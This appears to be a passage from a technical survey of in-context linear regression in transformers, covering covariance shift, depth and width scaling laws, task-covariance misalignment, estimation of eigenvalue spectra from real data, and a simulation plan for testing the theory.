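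Experiments confirmed this with 10-dimensional prompts of 20 examples and covariances that were random multiples of the identity. As the range of multiples widened from 1–2 to 1–8, the trained models needed more layers to reach a low loss.

Adding layers can make the model more sensitive to a shift in the covariance if each layer has its own weights. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a pretraining distribution for which one of the best possible sets of weights fails under a tiny shift, with an error that grows as 9ᴸ⁻¹. For example, suppose a two-layer model is trained on covariances I and 8I. If one layer takes a step of size 1 and the other a step of size 1/8, the training loss is zero, because one of the steps removes the whole error for each covariance. For a test covariance of 4.5I, the remaining fraction of β is (1 − 4.5)(1 − 4.5/8) = −1.53, and the loss is 2.3 times the signal variance.

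A looped model, which applies the same layer repeatedly, cannot specialise in this way. In the example, its best step size is 3/17, or 0.18. Its average training loss is 24% of the signal variance, well above zero, but its loss never exceeds 46% for any covariance between I and 8I. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that looped models generalise to other covariances whose eigenvalues lie in a slightly narrower range, provided that in pretraining every direction sometimes has close to the largest variance. In their experiments, looped models were more robust in every setting, and the gap was widest when pretraining used the fewest distinct covariances.

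Ordinary training may not always produce the brittle weights. Bordelon and colleagues show that, on rotated noiseless prompts, separate layers that start at zero stay equal throughout gradient flow. With a suitably larger learning rate, they follow the same path as the looped model. The proof depends on a smooth family of covariances and a symmetric initialisation. Gatmiry and colleagues saw the problem under conditions closer to a short list of covariances and a random initialisation.

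### A scaling law for time, width, depth and context

For rotated power-law covariances, Bordelon and colleagues derive how the loss depends jointly on the number of layers L, the prompt length M, the pretraining time t, and the width m, which is the number of dimensions of x that the model can represent.

The law needs one new quantity. The source exponent p measures how much signal is in the weak directions: the total signal variance in all directions beyond the k-th falls as λₖᵖ. For λₖ = k⁻ᵃ, this is k^(−ap). With the isotropic prior of the earlier sections, the tail falls as k^(1−a), so p = 1 − 1/a, which is 1/2 at a = 2. A geometric spectrum has p = 1. (Bordelon and colleagues write β for p, ν for a, N for the width and P for the prompt length.) Up to a constant in front of each term, the loss is

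t^(−p/(2+p)) + m^(−ap) + L^(−p) + M^(−ap).

A model of width m represents at most m directions, so the width term is the signal left in the tail, m^(−ap). Similarly, M noiseless examples determine at most M directions, which gives a context term of M^(−ap). Under the isotropic prior, the context term is M^(1−a), the same as the noiseless ridge rate. The law assumes noiseless labels. With noise of the same order as the signal, the context term should become the noisy ridge rate, M^(1/a−1), which equals M^(−p).

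Stability limits the step size to about 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, so L equal steps can only resolve eigenvalues above roughly λ₁/L. The signal below that level is of order L^(−p). This agrees with the table of losses by depth, where doubling the depth halves the loss for the geometric spectrum and multiplies it by about 0.7 for the power law. If the layers took the varying steps of Chebyshev iteration, L layers could resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/L², and the unresolved signal should fall as L^(−2p). The training dynamics above do not produce varying steps, because the layers stay equal.

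The time term describes how fast γ grows. With many layers, the loss is about Σᵢ ψ²λᵢe^(−2γλᵢ), which scales as γ^(−p). Gradient flow then increases γ at a rate proportional to γ^(−p−1), so γ grows as t^(1/(2+p)) and the loss falls as t^(−p/(2+p)). At a = 2 the loss exponent is 1/5, so halving this term takes 32 times as much training. The factor of 32 applies to a model that learns Γ directly. In a real linear-attention layer, γ is a product of five factors, since the input matrix enters twice, and the loss exponent becomes 5p/(5p + 2). Halving the term at a = 2 then takes about 3.5 times as much training.

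Rotation does not slow pretraining down. For a fixed covariance, Bordelon and colleagues find that the error in direction i shrinks as 1/(1 + Cψ²λᵢ³t) for a constant C, which is very slow in the weak directions. Summing over a power law gives a loss of order t^(−p/(2+p+1/a)), or t^(−1/6) at a = 2, slightly slower than for rotated covariances. (They print a different exponent, which would be 1/8 here, but it does not follow from their sum.)

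### The best shape of the model

Bordelon and colleagues take the total compute to be tM²m²L. For a fixed amount of compute, the best split between width and depth keeps their two terms in proportion, m^(−ap) ∝ L^(−p), which gives

L ∝ mᵃ.

The m-th direction has an eigenvalue of order m⁻ᵃ, and resolving it takes about mᵃ steps, so depth should grow as width to the power a. At a = 2, a model of twice the width should have four times the depth. The common practice of increasing width and depth by the same factor would correspond to a = 1, the edge of the range in which the total variance is finite.

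By the same argument, halving the loss at a = 2 takes 2 times the width, 4 times the depth, 2 times the prompt length and 32 times the training time, or about 2,000 times the compute. With the faster dynamics of a real linear-attention layer, it takes about 220 times as much.

These figures illustrate the exponents and are not a recipe. The derivation limits one resource at a time and leaves the other three unlimited, and the sum of four terms interpolates between those limits. The derivation also assumes linear attention and represents limited width as a fixed projection. Softmax models trained with Adam also improved with depth in the paper's experiments, which supports the qualitative conclusion but does not test L ∝ mᵃ.

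### When the tasks change but the inputs do not

Whitening the inputs makes a change of covariance much less harmful. Suppose the inputs of every prompt, in pretraining and testing, are first whitened using their own covariance. The inputs are then always isotropic, and only the covariance of the task vector changes, from ψ²H to ψ²H′. In these coordinates the layer keeps the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + q_N) of each coefficient, where λᵢ is the pretraining eigenvalue. This fraction never exceeds 1, so the layer cannot overshoot in a long prompt.

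With the settings of the first table, whitening reduces the excess risk on the power law from 540 to 0.50 for the layer pretrained on the flat spectrum. The excess risk is the same on any test spectrum with total variance 1, because the layer shrinks all directions equally. However, whitening requires an estimate of each prompt's covariance.

Letey and colleagues give an exact high-dimensional theory of this case, including the effect of a finite pretraining set. Their inputs are isotropic, and the task covariance is C_train in pretraining and C_test afterwards. The error is the sum of two terms. One depends on C_test only through its trace. The other, the misalignment error, is

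tr(C_test K)/d,

where K is a matrix built from C_train, the noise, the prompt length and the numbers of pretraining tasks and prompts.

K has the same principal directions as C_train, but its eigenvalues are in the opposite order, so it is largest in the directions that were weakest in pretraining. This ordering is proved for more than d² pretraining prompts and conjectured otherwise. K resembles C_train⁻¹, but with the weak directions damped to reflect what a finite prompt and a finite pretraining set can resolve. With unlimited pretraining, its eigenvalue in direction i is the square of the fraction of the coefficient that the layer fails to recover, which is (q_N/(λᵢ + q_N))² when ψ² = 1.

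The measure also works for a model that differs greatly from the one the theory analyzes. Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer with MLPs on 20-dimensional regression prompts of 40 examples, where the task variance in direction i was proportional to i^(−0.9). They then tested it on other power laws and on low-rank task covariances. The misalignment error and the measured error ranked the test covariances almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99.

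Two simpler measures did almost as well. Replacing K by the damped inverse alone gave 0.98, and tr(C_test C_train⁻¹) gave 0.96. Centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity measure for neural representations, gave only 0.39. How well a measure ranks test covariances therefore depends mainly on weighting each direction by the inverse of its pretraining variance, and little on the exact form of K. All the test covariances shared their principal directions with C_train, so the experiment did not test how well the measure ranks rotated tasks.

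Pretraining on more distinct tasks can increase the error. Letey and colleagues found this in simulations with 120 dimensions when they tested the linear model on tasks confined to a single direction that was weak in pretraining. A larger pool of tasks gives the layer a more accurate estimate of C_train, so it shrinks the weak directions accordingly, but these test tasks lie along one of them.

Pretraining on the test distribution is not always best. With d = 100, prompts of 100 examples and test tasks with variances proportional to i^(−0.9), the theory predicts a markedly lower error when the pretraining power law is steeper than the test one and the pool of distinct tasks is small. The steeper law concentrates the few available tasks on the strongest directions, and learning to use those well reduces the error more than estimating all 100 poorly. If the pretraining spectrum is much too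 steep, the error rises again because the pool hardly covers the weaker directions.

The advantage of a steeper pretraining spectrum fades as the pool of pretraining tasks grows. It must disappear with unlimited pretraining, because the layer that minimises the pretraining loss is then also the best layer for the test distribution. The steeper spectrum acts as a regulariser when pretraining tasks are scarce, but without whitening it is only safe if the strong directions in pretraining are also the strong ones at test time.

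## Estimating the spectrum and testing the prediction

Every prediction so far uses the eigenvalues of H. For real data, we have to estimate them from a finite sample of n input vectors, and sampling noise can make one kind of spectrum look like another.

### A procedure for real data

The estimate needs only inputs, not labels, so n can be much larger than the prompt length M. Subtract the mean from the vectors, since otherwise it appears as a spurious large eigenvalue, and compute the eigenvalues λ̂ᵢ of their covariance. The vectors should be in the form in which the model will receive them. Then:

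1. Find the resolution threshold μ_M = σ²/(ψ²M). If labelled prompts are available, the ridge penalty k with the lowest average error on held-out labels estimates σ²/ψ², and k/M estimates the threshold. The variance of the labels is ψ²tr(H) + σ², so ψ² is that variance divided by tr(H) + k.
2. Plot the eigenvalues against their rank, once on log-log axes and once with only the eigenvalue on a log scale. A power law is a straight line on the first plot and a geometric spectrum is one on the second. A flat spectrum is level on both and then drops off a cliff.
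3. Fit a curve only to eigenvalues between about a tenth of the threshold and ten times the threshold. Outside this range, only the number of large eigenvalues and the total of the small ones matter much.
4. Put the eigenvalues themselves into the effective dimension Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) and the equation for the excess risk ε.

The last step matters most, because the fit in step 3 often rests on very few points. With σ² = ψ² = 1 and M = 100, the range covers ranks 4 to 31 of the spectrum i⁻², but only ranks 4 to 9 of the spectrum 2⁻ⁱ. Six eigenvalues are hardly enough to tell a geometric spectrum from a steep power law, but the effective dimension can be computed without making that distinction.

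If the task vectors have an uneven covariance Ψ, the eigenvalues of Ψ^½HΨ^½ replace those of H throughout.

### Sampling noise makes a flat spectrum decay

Suppose the inputs have d uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The true spectrum is flat, but the sample eigenvalues are not equal. For large d and n they follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution and spread over the range

λ(1 − √(d/n))² to λ(1 + √(d/n))².

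When every true eigenvalue is λ and d/n = 0.5, the sample eigenvalues run from 0.086λ to 2.91λ, a 34-fold spread. For example, with 100 directions, 200 vectors and true eigenvalues of 0.01, the sample eigenvalues run from about 0.029 down to 0.0009. On log-linear axes, the largest two thirds lie close to a straight line, halving about every 28 ranks, so this spectrum is easy to mistake for a geometric one. Keeping the sample eigenvalues within 10% of the true value takes about 400 vectors per dimension.

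A large data set can have too few samples for reliable covariance estimates once it is divided into groups. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) collects 20 million token positions from each of three language models with 2,048-dimensional representations, and groups the positions by the next token. Only 218, 211 and 120 groups, respectively, had enough positions for a reliable estimate of their own covariance.

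Two checks help distinguish real decay from sampling noise. The first is to repeat the estimate with half of the vectors. Real decay changes little, but the spread from sampling noise widens (for a flat spectrum with eigenvalue λ, it reaches from zero to 4λ at d/n = 1). The second is to take the principal directions from one half of the data and measure the variance of the other half along them. If the spectrum is flat, these held-out variances are equal up to noise.

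The effective dimension suffers much less, because it averages over the eigenvalues. In the example with 100 directions and 200 vectors, its true value at μ = 0.01 is 50, and the sample eigenvalues give 43.8. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives a closed formula for the uncorrelated case:

d · [1 − (√((1 − γ + k)² + 4γk) − (1 − γ + k))/(2γ)],

where γ is d/n (strictly d/(n − 1)) and k is the threshold divided by the common eigenvalue. Setting γ = 0.5 and k = 1 gives the 43.8. If real data give a value close to this formula's, the decay in their sample spectrum may be nothing but noise.

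The remaining bias can be corrected. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) relates the effective dimension of a sample covariance to that of the true one. For independent vectors, the sample value D̂ at threshold μ equals the true value at the higher threshold μ/(1 − D̂/n). The true value at μ can therefore be found by evaluating the sample formula at μ(1 − D/n), starting with D = D̂ and repeating until D stops changing. The correction is small even with few vectors. For the spectrum i⁻² and μ = 0.01, the uncorrected value from 50 vectors is 13.0, and the true value is 15.2.

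The same relation gives a short cut that skips the spectrum altogether. The raised threshold for n = M is exactly the one that appears in the equation for ε. So draw M unlabelled inputs, compute D̂ from their covariance at μ_M, average over several draws, and the predicted excess risk of ridge regression is

ε = σ²D̂/(M − D̂).

If this differs by more than a few per cent from the value computed from all the eigenvalues, one of the two calculations probably contains a mistake.

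Sampling distorts the exponent of a power law, so estimating the true exponent, for instance to extrapolate to longer prompts, requires a theory of that distortion. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) derives one for exponents above 1. Its formula predicts the sample eigenvalues from the true decay rate, and can also be used to infer the decay rate from the observed eigenvalues.

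### Truncated and broken power laws

A power-law spectrum in d dimensions stops at rank d, and the sample covariance of n centred vectors has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. These cutoffs matter most when the eigenvalues decay slowly. For λᵢ = i^(−1.1), σ² = ψ² = 1 and M = 100, the rate formula (a/(a − 1))·M^(1/a−1) gives an excess risk of 7.2, but most of that comes from directions beyond the hundredth. In 100 dimensions, the min formula gives 0.93.

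A spectrum may also change slope partway. Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026), in *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, fitted spectra of image patches and found that a broken power law, with one exponent up to a breakpoint and a larger one after it, had the lowest validation error in every case. For 32×32 patches from the BSDS500 photographs (3,072 dimensions), the exponent is 1.20 up to about rank 270 and 2.54 afterwards.

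For a spectrum of that shape with total variance 1, and again σ² = ψ² = 1 and M = 100, the min formula gives an error of 0.50. Extending the first exponent to infinitely many directions gives 0.84, and extending it only to rank 3,072 gives 0.60. An analyst who fits a slope near the threshold (here at rank 14) and extends it indefinitely therefore overestimates the error by about two thirds, mostly because the real spectrum ends.

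The spectrum of learned features can have even more pieces. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) solves the training of a wide two-layer linear network exactly. The input spectrum has exponent α, and the strength of the target function along the same directions falls with exponent β. During training, the local exponent (the slope at a given rank) can be α, 3α + β, α + β or α + β/2. With α = β = 1, these are 1, 4, 2 and 1.5. The network learns the modes one after another, so several of these slopes can appear in one spectrum. If training hardly changes the features, the exponent stays at α.

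### Spectra that researchers have measured

| Data | Exponent | Ranks fitted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, 8×8 | 1.57–1.85 | 8–48 | Karimian and colleagues |
| Image patches, 16×16 | 1.38–1.60 | 8–192 | Karimian and colleagues |
| Image patches, 32×32 | 1.24–1.38 | 8 to 319 or 399 | Karimian and colleagues |
| Audio, windows of 512 and 2,048 samples | 1.42–1.55 and 1.19–1.24 | 8–128 and 8–399 | Karimian and colleagues |

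The exponent falls as the patches grow, so it describes images only at a given patch size. Across the image sets, an exponential curve had between 2.4 and 20 times the test error of a power law, so the geometric spectrum is a poor model of photographs. The power law is only approximate. Within the fitted ranks, the ratio of the eigenvalues to the fitted law varies by a factor of about 2.4. The first few eigenvalues, which carry brightness and colour, can lie well above the power law, and the last ones fall off faster because blur and compression remove fine detail. All of these curves fit the audio spectra much less well.

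Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, obtained an exponent of 1.35 for whole CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes) over ranks 11 to 200. Over ranks 1 to 100 it was 1.29, and they warn that only slopes from the same window are comparable. They also found that the exponent fell to 0.95 by the last layer of a random four-layer ReLU network. In trained networks, the last layer had a steeper spectrum than the input, with exponents between 1.40 and 1.53, while exponents in the middle layers were as low as 0.33. Their window starts at rank 11 because the ten class means dominate the top of a trained network's spectrum. An in-context regression on learned features therefore has a different spectrum from one on the raw images, and that spectrum depends strongly on which layer supplies the features.

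*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also reports power-law spectra in the activations of language models, and uses the exponent to measure how evenly a model spreads its representations.

Neural recordings also contain measurement noise, which has its own spectrum. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used brain scans of people who viewed about 10,000 photographs several times. They found directions shared by two viewings of the same images and measured the covariance between the viewings along those directions on held-out images. Noise that differs between viewings averages to zero in this estimate. The spectrum followed a power law with exponent about 1.6 over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, although they caution that the exponent depends on the estimator.

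Earlier work found a power-law exponent close to 1 in mouse visual cortex. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reported the same for macaques, using only 166 neurons. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reanalyses the mouse case with better estimators and finds a broken power law whose later part decays faster than 1/i.

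Noise should be removed to support a claim about the brain, but kept to predict the error of a model that takes the recordings as input, because those inputs include the noise. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* estimates the signal and noise covariances separately, which allows either calculation.

Most of the image measurements have exponents between 1.25 and 1.85. If such a power law continued indefinitely, halving the ridge error would take 32 times as many examples at an exponent of 1.25 and 4.5 times as many at 1.85. An error of 0.1 in the exponent therefore changes the estimated number of examples greatly when the exponent is near 1, which is another reason to compute the effective dimension directly.

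### The published tests of the three-spectrum theory

Wu and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data in five experiments, the first four on the one-step model xᵀΓXᵀy/M.

The first is the base experiment (d = 100, M = N = 200), run for the spectra 2⁻ⁱ and i⁻² with each power of ten from 10 to 100,000 tasks. The error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. In the second they varied d from 10 to 100, and the error hardly changed. For 2⁻ⁱ the formulas predict no change at all. For i⁻² they predict that the best layer's excess risk rises from 0.10 to 0.17, which is easy to overlook once the label noise brings the totals to 1.10 and 1.17. The figure's caption extends the finding to ordinary least squares, and there it cannot hold exactly. For Gaussian inputs and M > d + 1, least squares has an excess risk of

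σ²d/(M − d − 1)

for every spectrum, which is 0.05 at d = 10 and 1.01 at d = 100. A solver that drops very weak directions would hide this for 2⁻ⁱ, but not for i⁻².

The third experiment used d = 20 and pretraining prompts of N = 40 examples, and varied the test length M. The layer was close to ridge when M was near 40 and did worse than ridge when M was much smaller. The exact formulas give the same pattern, but they also show that the plot is weak evidence about rates. For eigenvalues 2⁻ⁱ, the best layer has an excess risk of 0.21 at M = 40, where ridge has 0.13, and 0.63 at M = 10, where ridge has 0.36. The gap more than triples, but the ratio only rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

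The fourth is the experiment with altered labels, in which uniform noise did no harm but replacing βᵀx with its sigmoid or square made the error much worse. Symmetry explains both failures. The layer's prediction changes sign when x does, so it cannot reproduce the sigmoid's constant offset of ½, which alone adds 0.25 to the error. The square is worse still because it doesn't change sign with x. It is therefore uncorrelated with any prediction the layer can make, and the best Γ is zero. Always predicting zero gives a total error of 6 for the geometric spectrum, the lowest any layer of this form can reach. Subtracting the average label in the prompt would remove most of the sigmoid's offset but would not help the layer predict the square.

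The last experiment used a three-layer transformer and λᵢ = i⁻⁴, and the transformer's error also approached that of ridge. The settings were d = 20, N = M = 40, σ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, with the Adam optimiser and 64 sequences per task. This problem is easy because the effective dimension is only 3.4.

The experiments support the direction of the theory's predictions but do not test its rates. None fits an exponent to the measured errors, and the runs stay far below the N³ condition. None uses a flat spectrum either, which is where the theory predicts the largest failures. In the base experiment, the effective dimension at M = 200 is about 7 for 2⁻ⁱ and 19 for i⁻², while a flat spectrum with s = 100 would have 59. The transformer test by Letey and colleagues, also in 20 dimensions, ranked test covariances and did not measure rates.

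### A simulation that covers the gaps

A laptop can run the missing comparison, because everything except a trained transformer needs only small matrix calculations. The simulation uses a chosen d and spectrum, with the eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1. Each prompt has its own β, with variance ψ² per coordinate. Each input has coordinates xᵢ = √λᵢ·zᵢ, where z is a fresh standard normal vector, and its label is βᵀx plus noise of variance σ². Working in the principal directions loses no generality for ridge or the one-step model. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so for a trained transformer it is safer to apply one fixed random rotation to all inputs.

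Compare five predictors on the same prompts: always zero, ridge with penalty σ²/ψ², ordinary least squares, the layer with the best Γ from the formula, and a layer with trained Γ. The fourth separates errors of the theory from errors of training. Vary M first with N fixed, then the spectrum, then the number of pretraining tasks and the noise. For d = 100, N = 200 and σ² = ψ² = 1, the formulas give these excess risks:

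| Spectrum | Layer, M = 25 | Ridge, M = 25 | Layer, M = 200 | Ridge, M = 200 | Layer, M = 800 | Ridge, M = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Geometric | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The flat-spectrum cell at M = 25 is the most informative, because the layer's error there should be more than twice that of a predictor that ignores the prompt.

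The number of prompts a simulation needs depends on how it scores predictions. For the geometric spectrum at M = 100, the excess risk of ridge is about 0.065. Estimating it with a standard error of 1% of that value takes more than five million prompts if predictions are compared with the noisy label y, because the label noise is much larger than the excess risk. Comparing them with βᵀx takes about 27,500. If the predictor has an explicit estimate β̂, about 2,500 prompts are enough, because the sum Σ λᵢ(β̂ᵢ − βᵢ)² averages over the query exactly.

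Fitted exponents can differ from the asymptotic rate even in a clean simulation. In the power-law row, the ridge error falls as M^(−0.52) between 25 and 200 examples and as M^(−0.56) between 200 and 800, although the theoretical rate is M^(−1/2). The slope steepens because the spectrum is cut off at 100 dimensions. The geometric row gives slopes of −0.79 and −0.84, and a power law with exponent a near 5 would give similar values. It is therefore better to compare a measured slope with the formula's slope over the same context lengths than with the asymptotic rate.

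Several results point to a wrong setting:

- The zero predictor's average error differs from ψ²tr(H). The usual cause is multiplying z by λᵢ instead of √λᵢ.
- Another predictor beats ridge by more than the standard error. The penalty is probably wrong by a factor of M, because some libraries minimise the average squared error and others the sum.
- Least squares at d = 100 and M = 200 does not give 1.01 for every spectrum. If it gives less, the solver is discarding weak directions.
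- The trained layer does worse than always predicting zero at M = N. The step size is too large, or the number of tasks is too small for it.
- The layer's error rises as the test prompt gets longer. The code has most likely left out the division by M.
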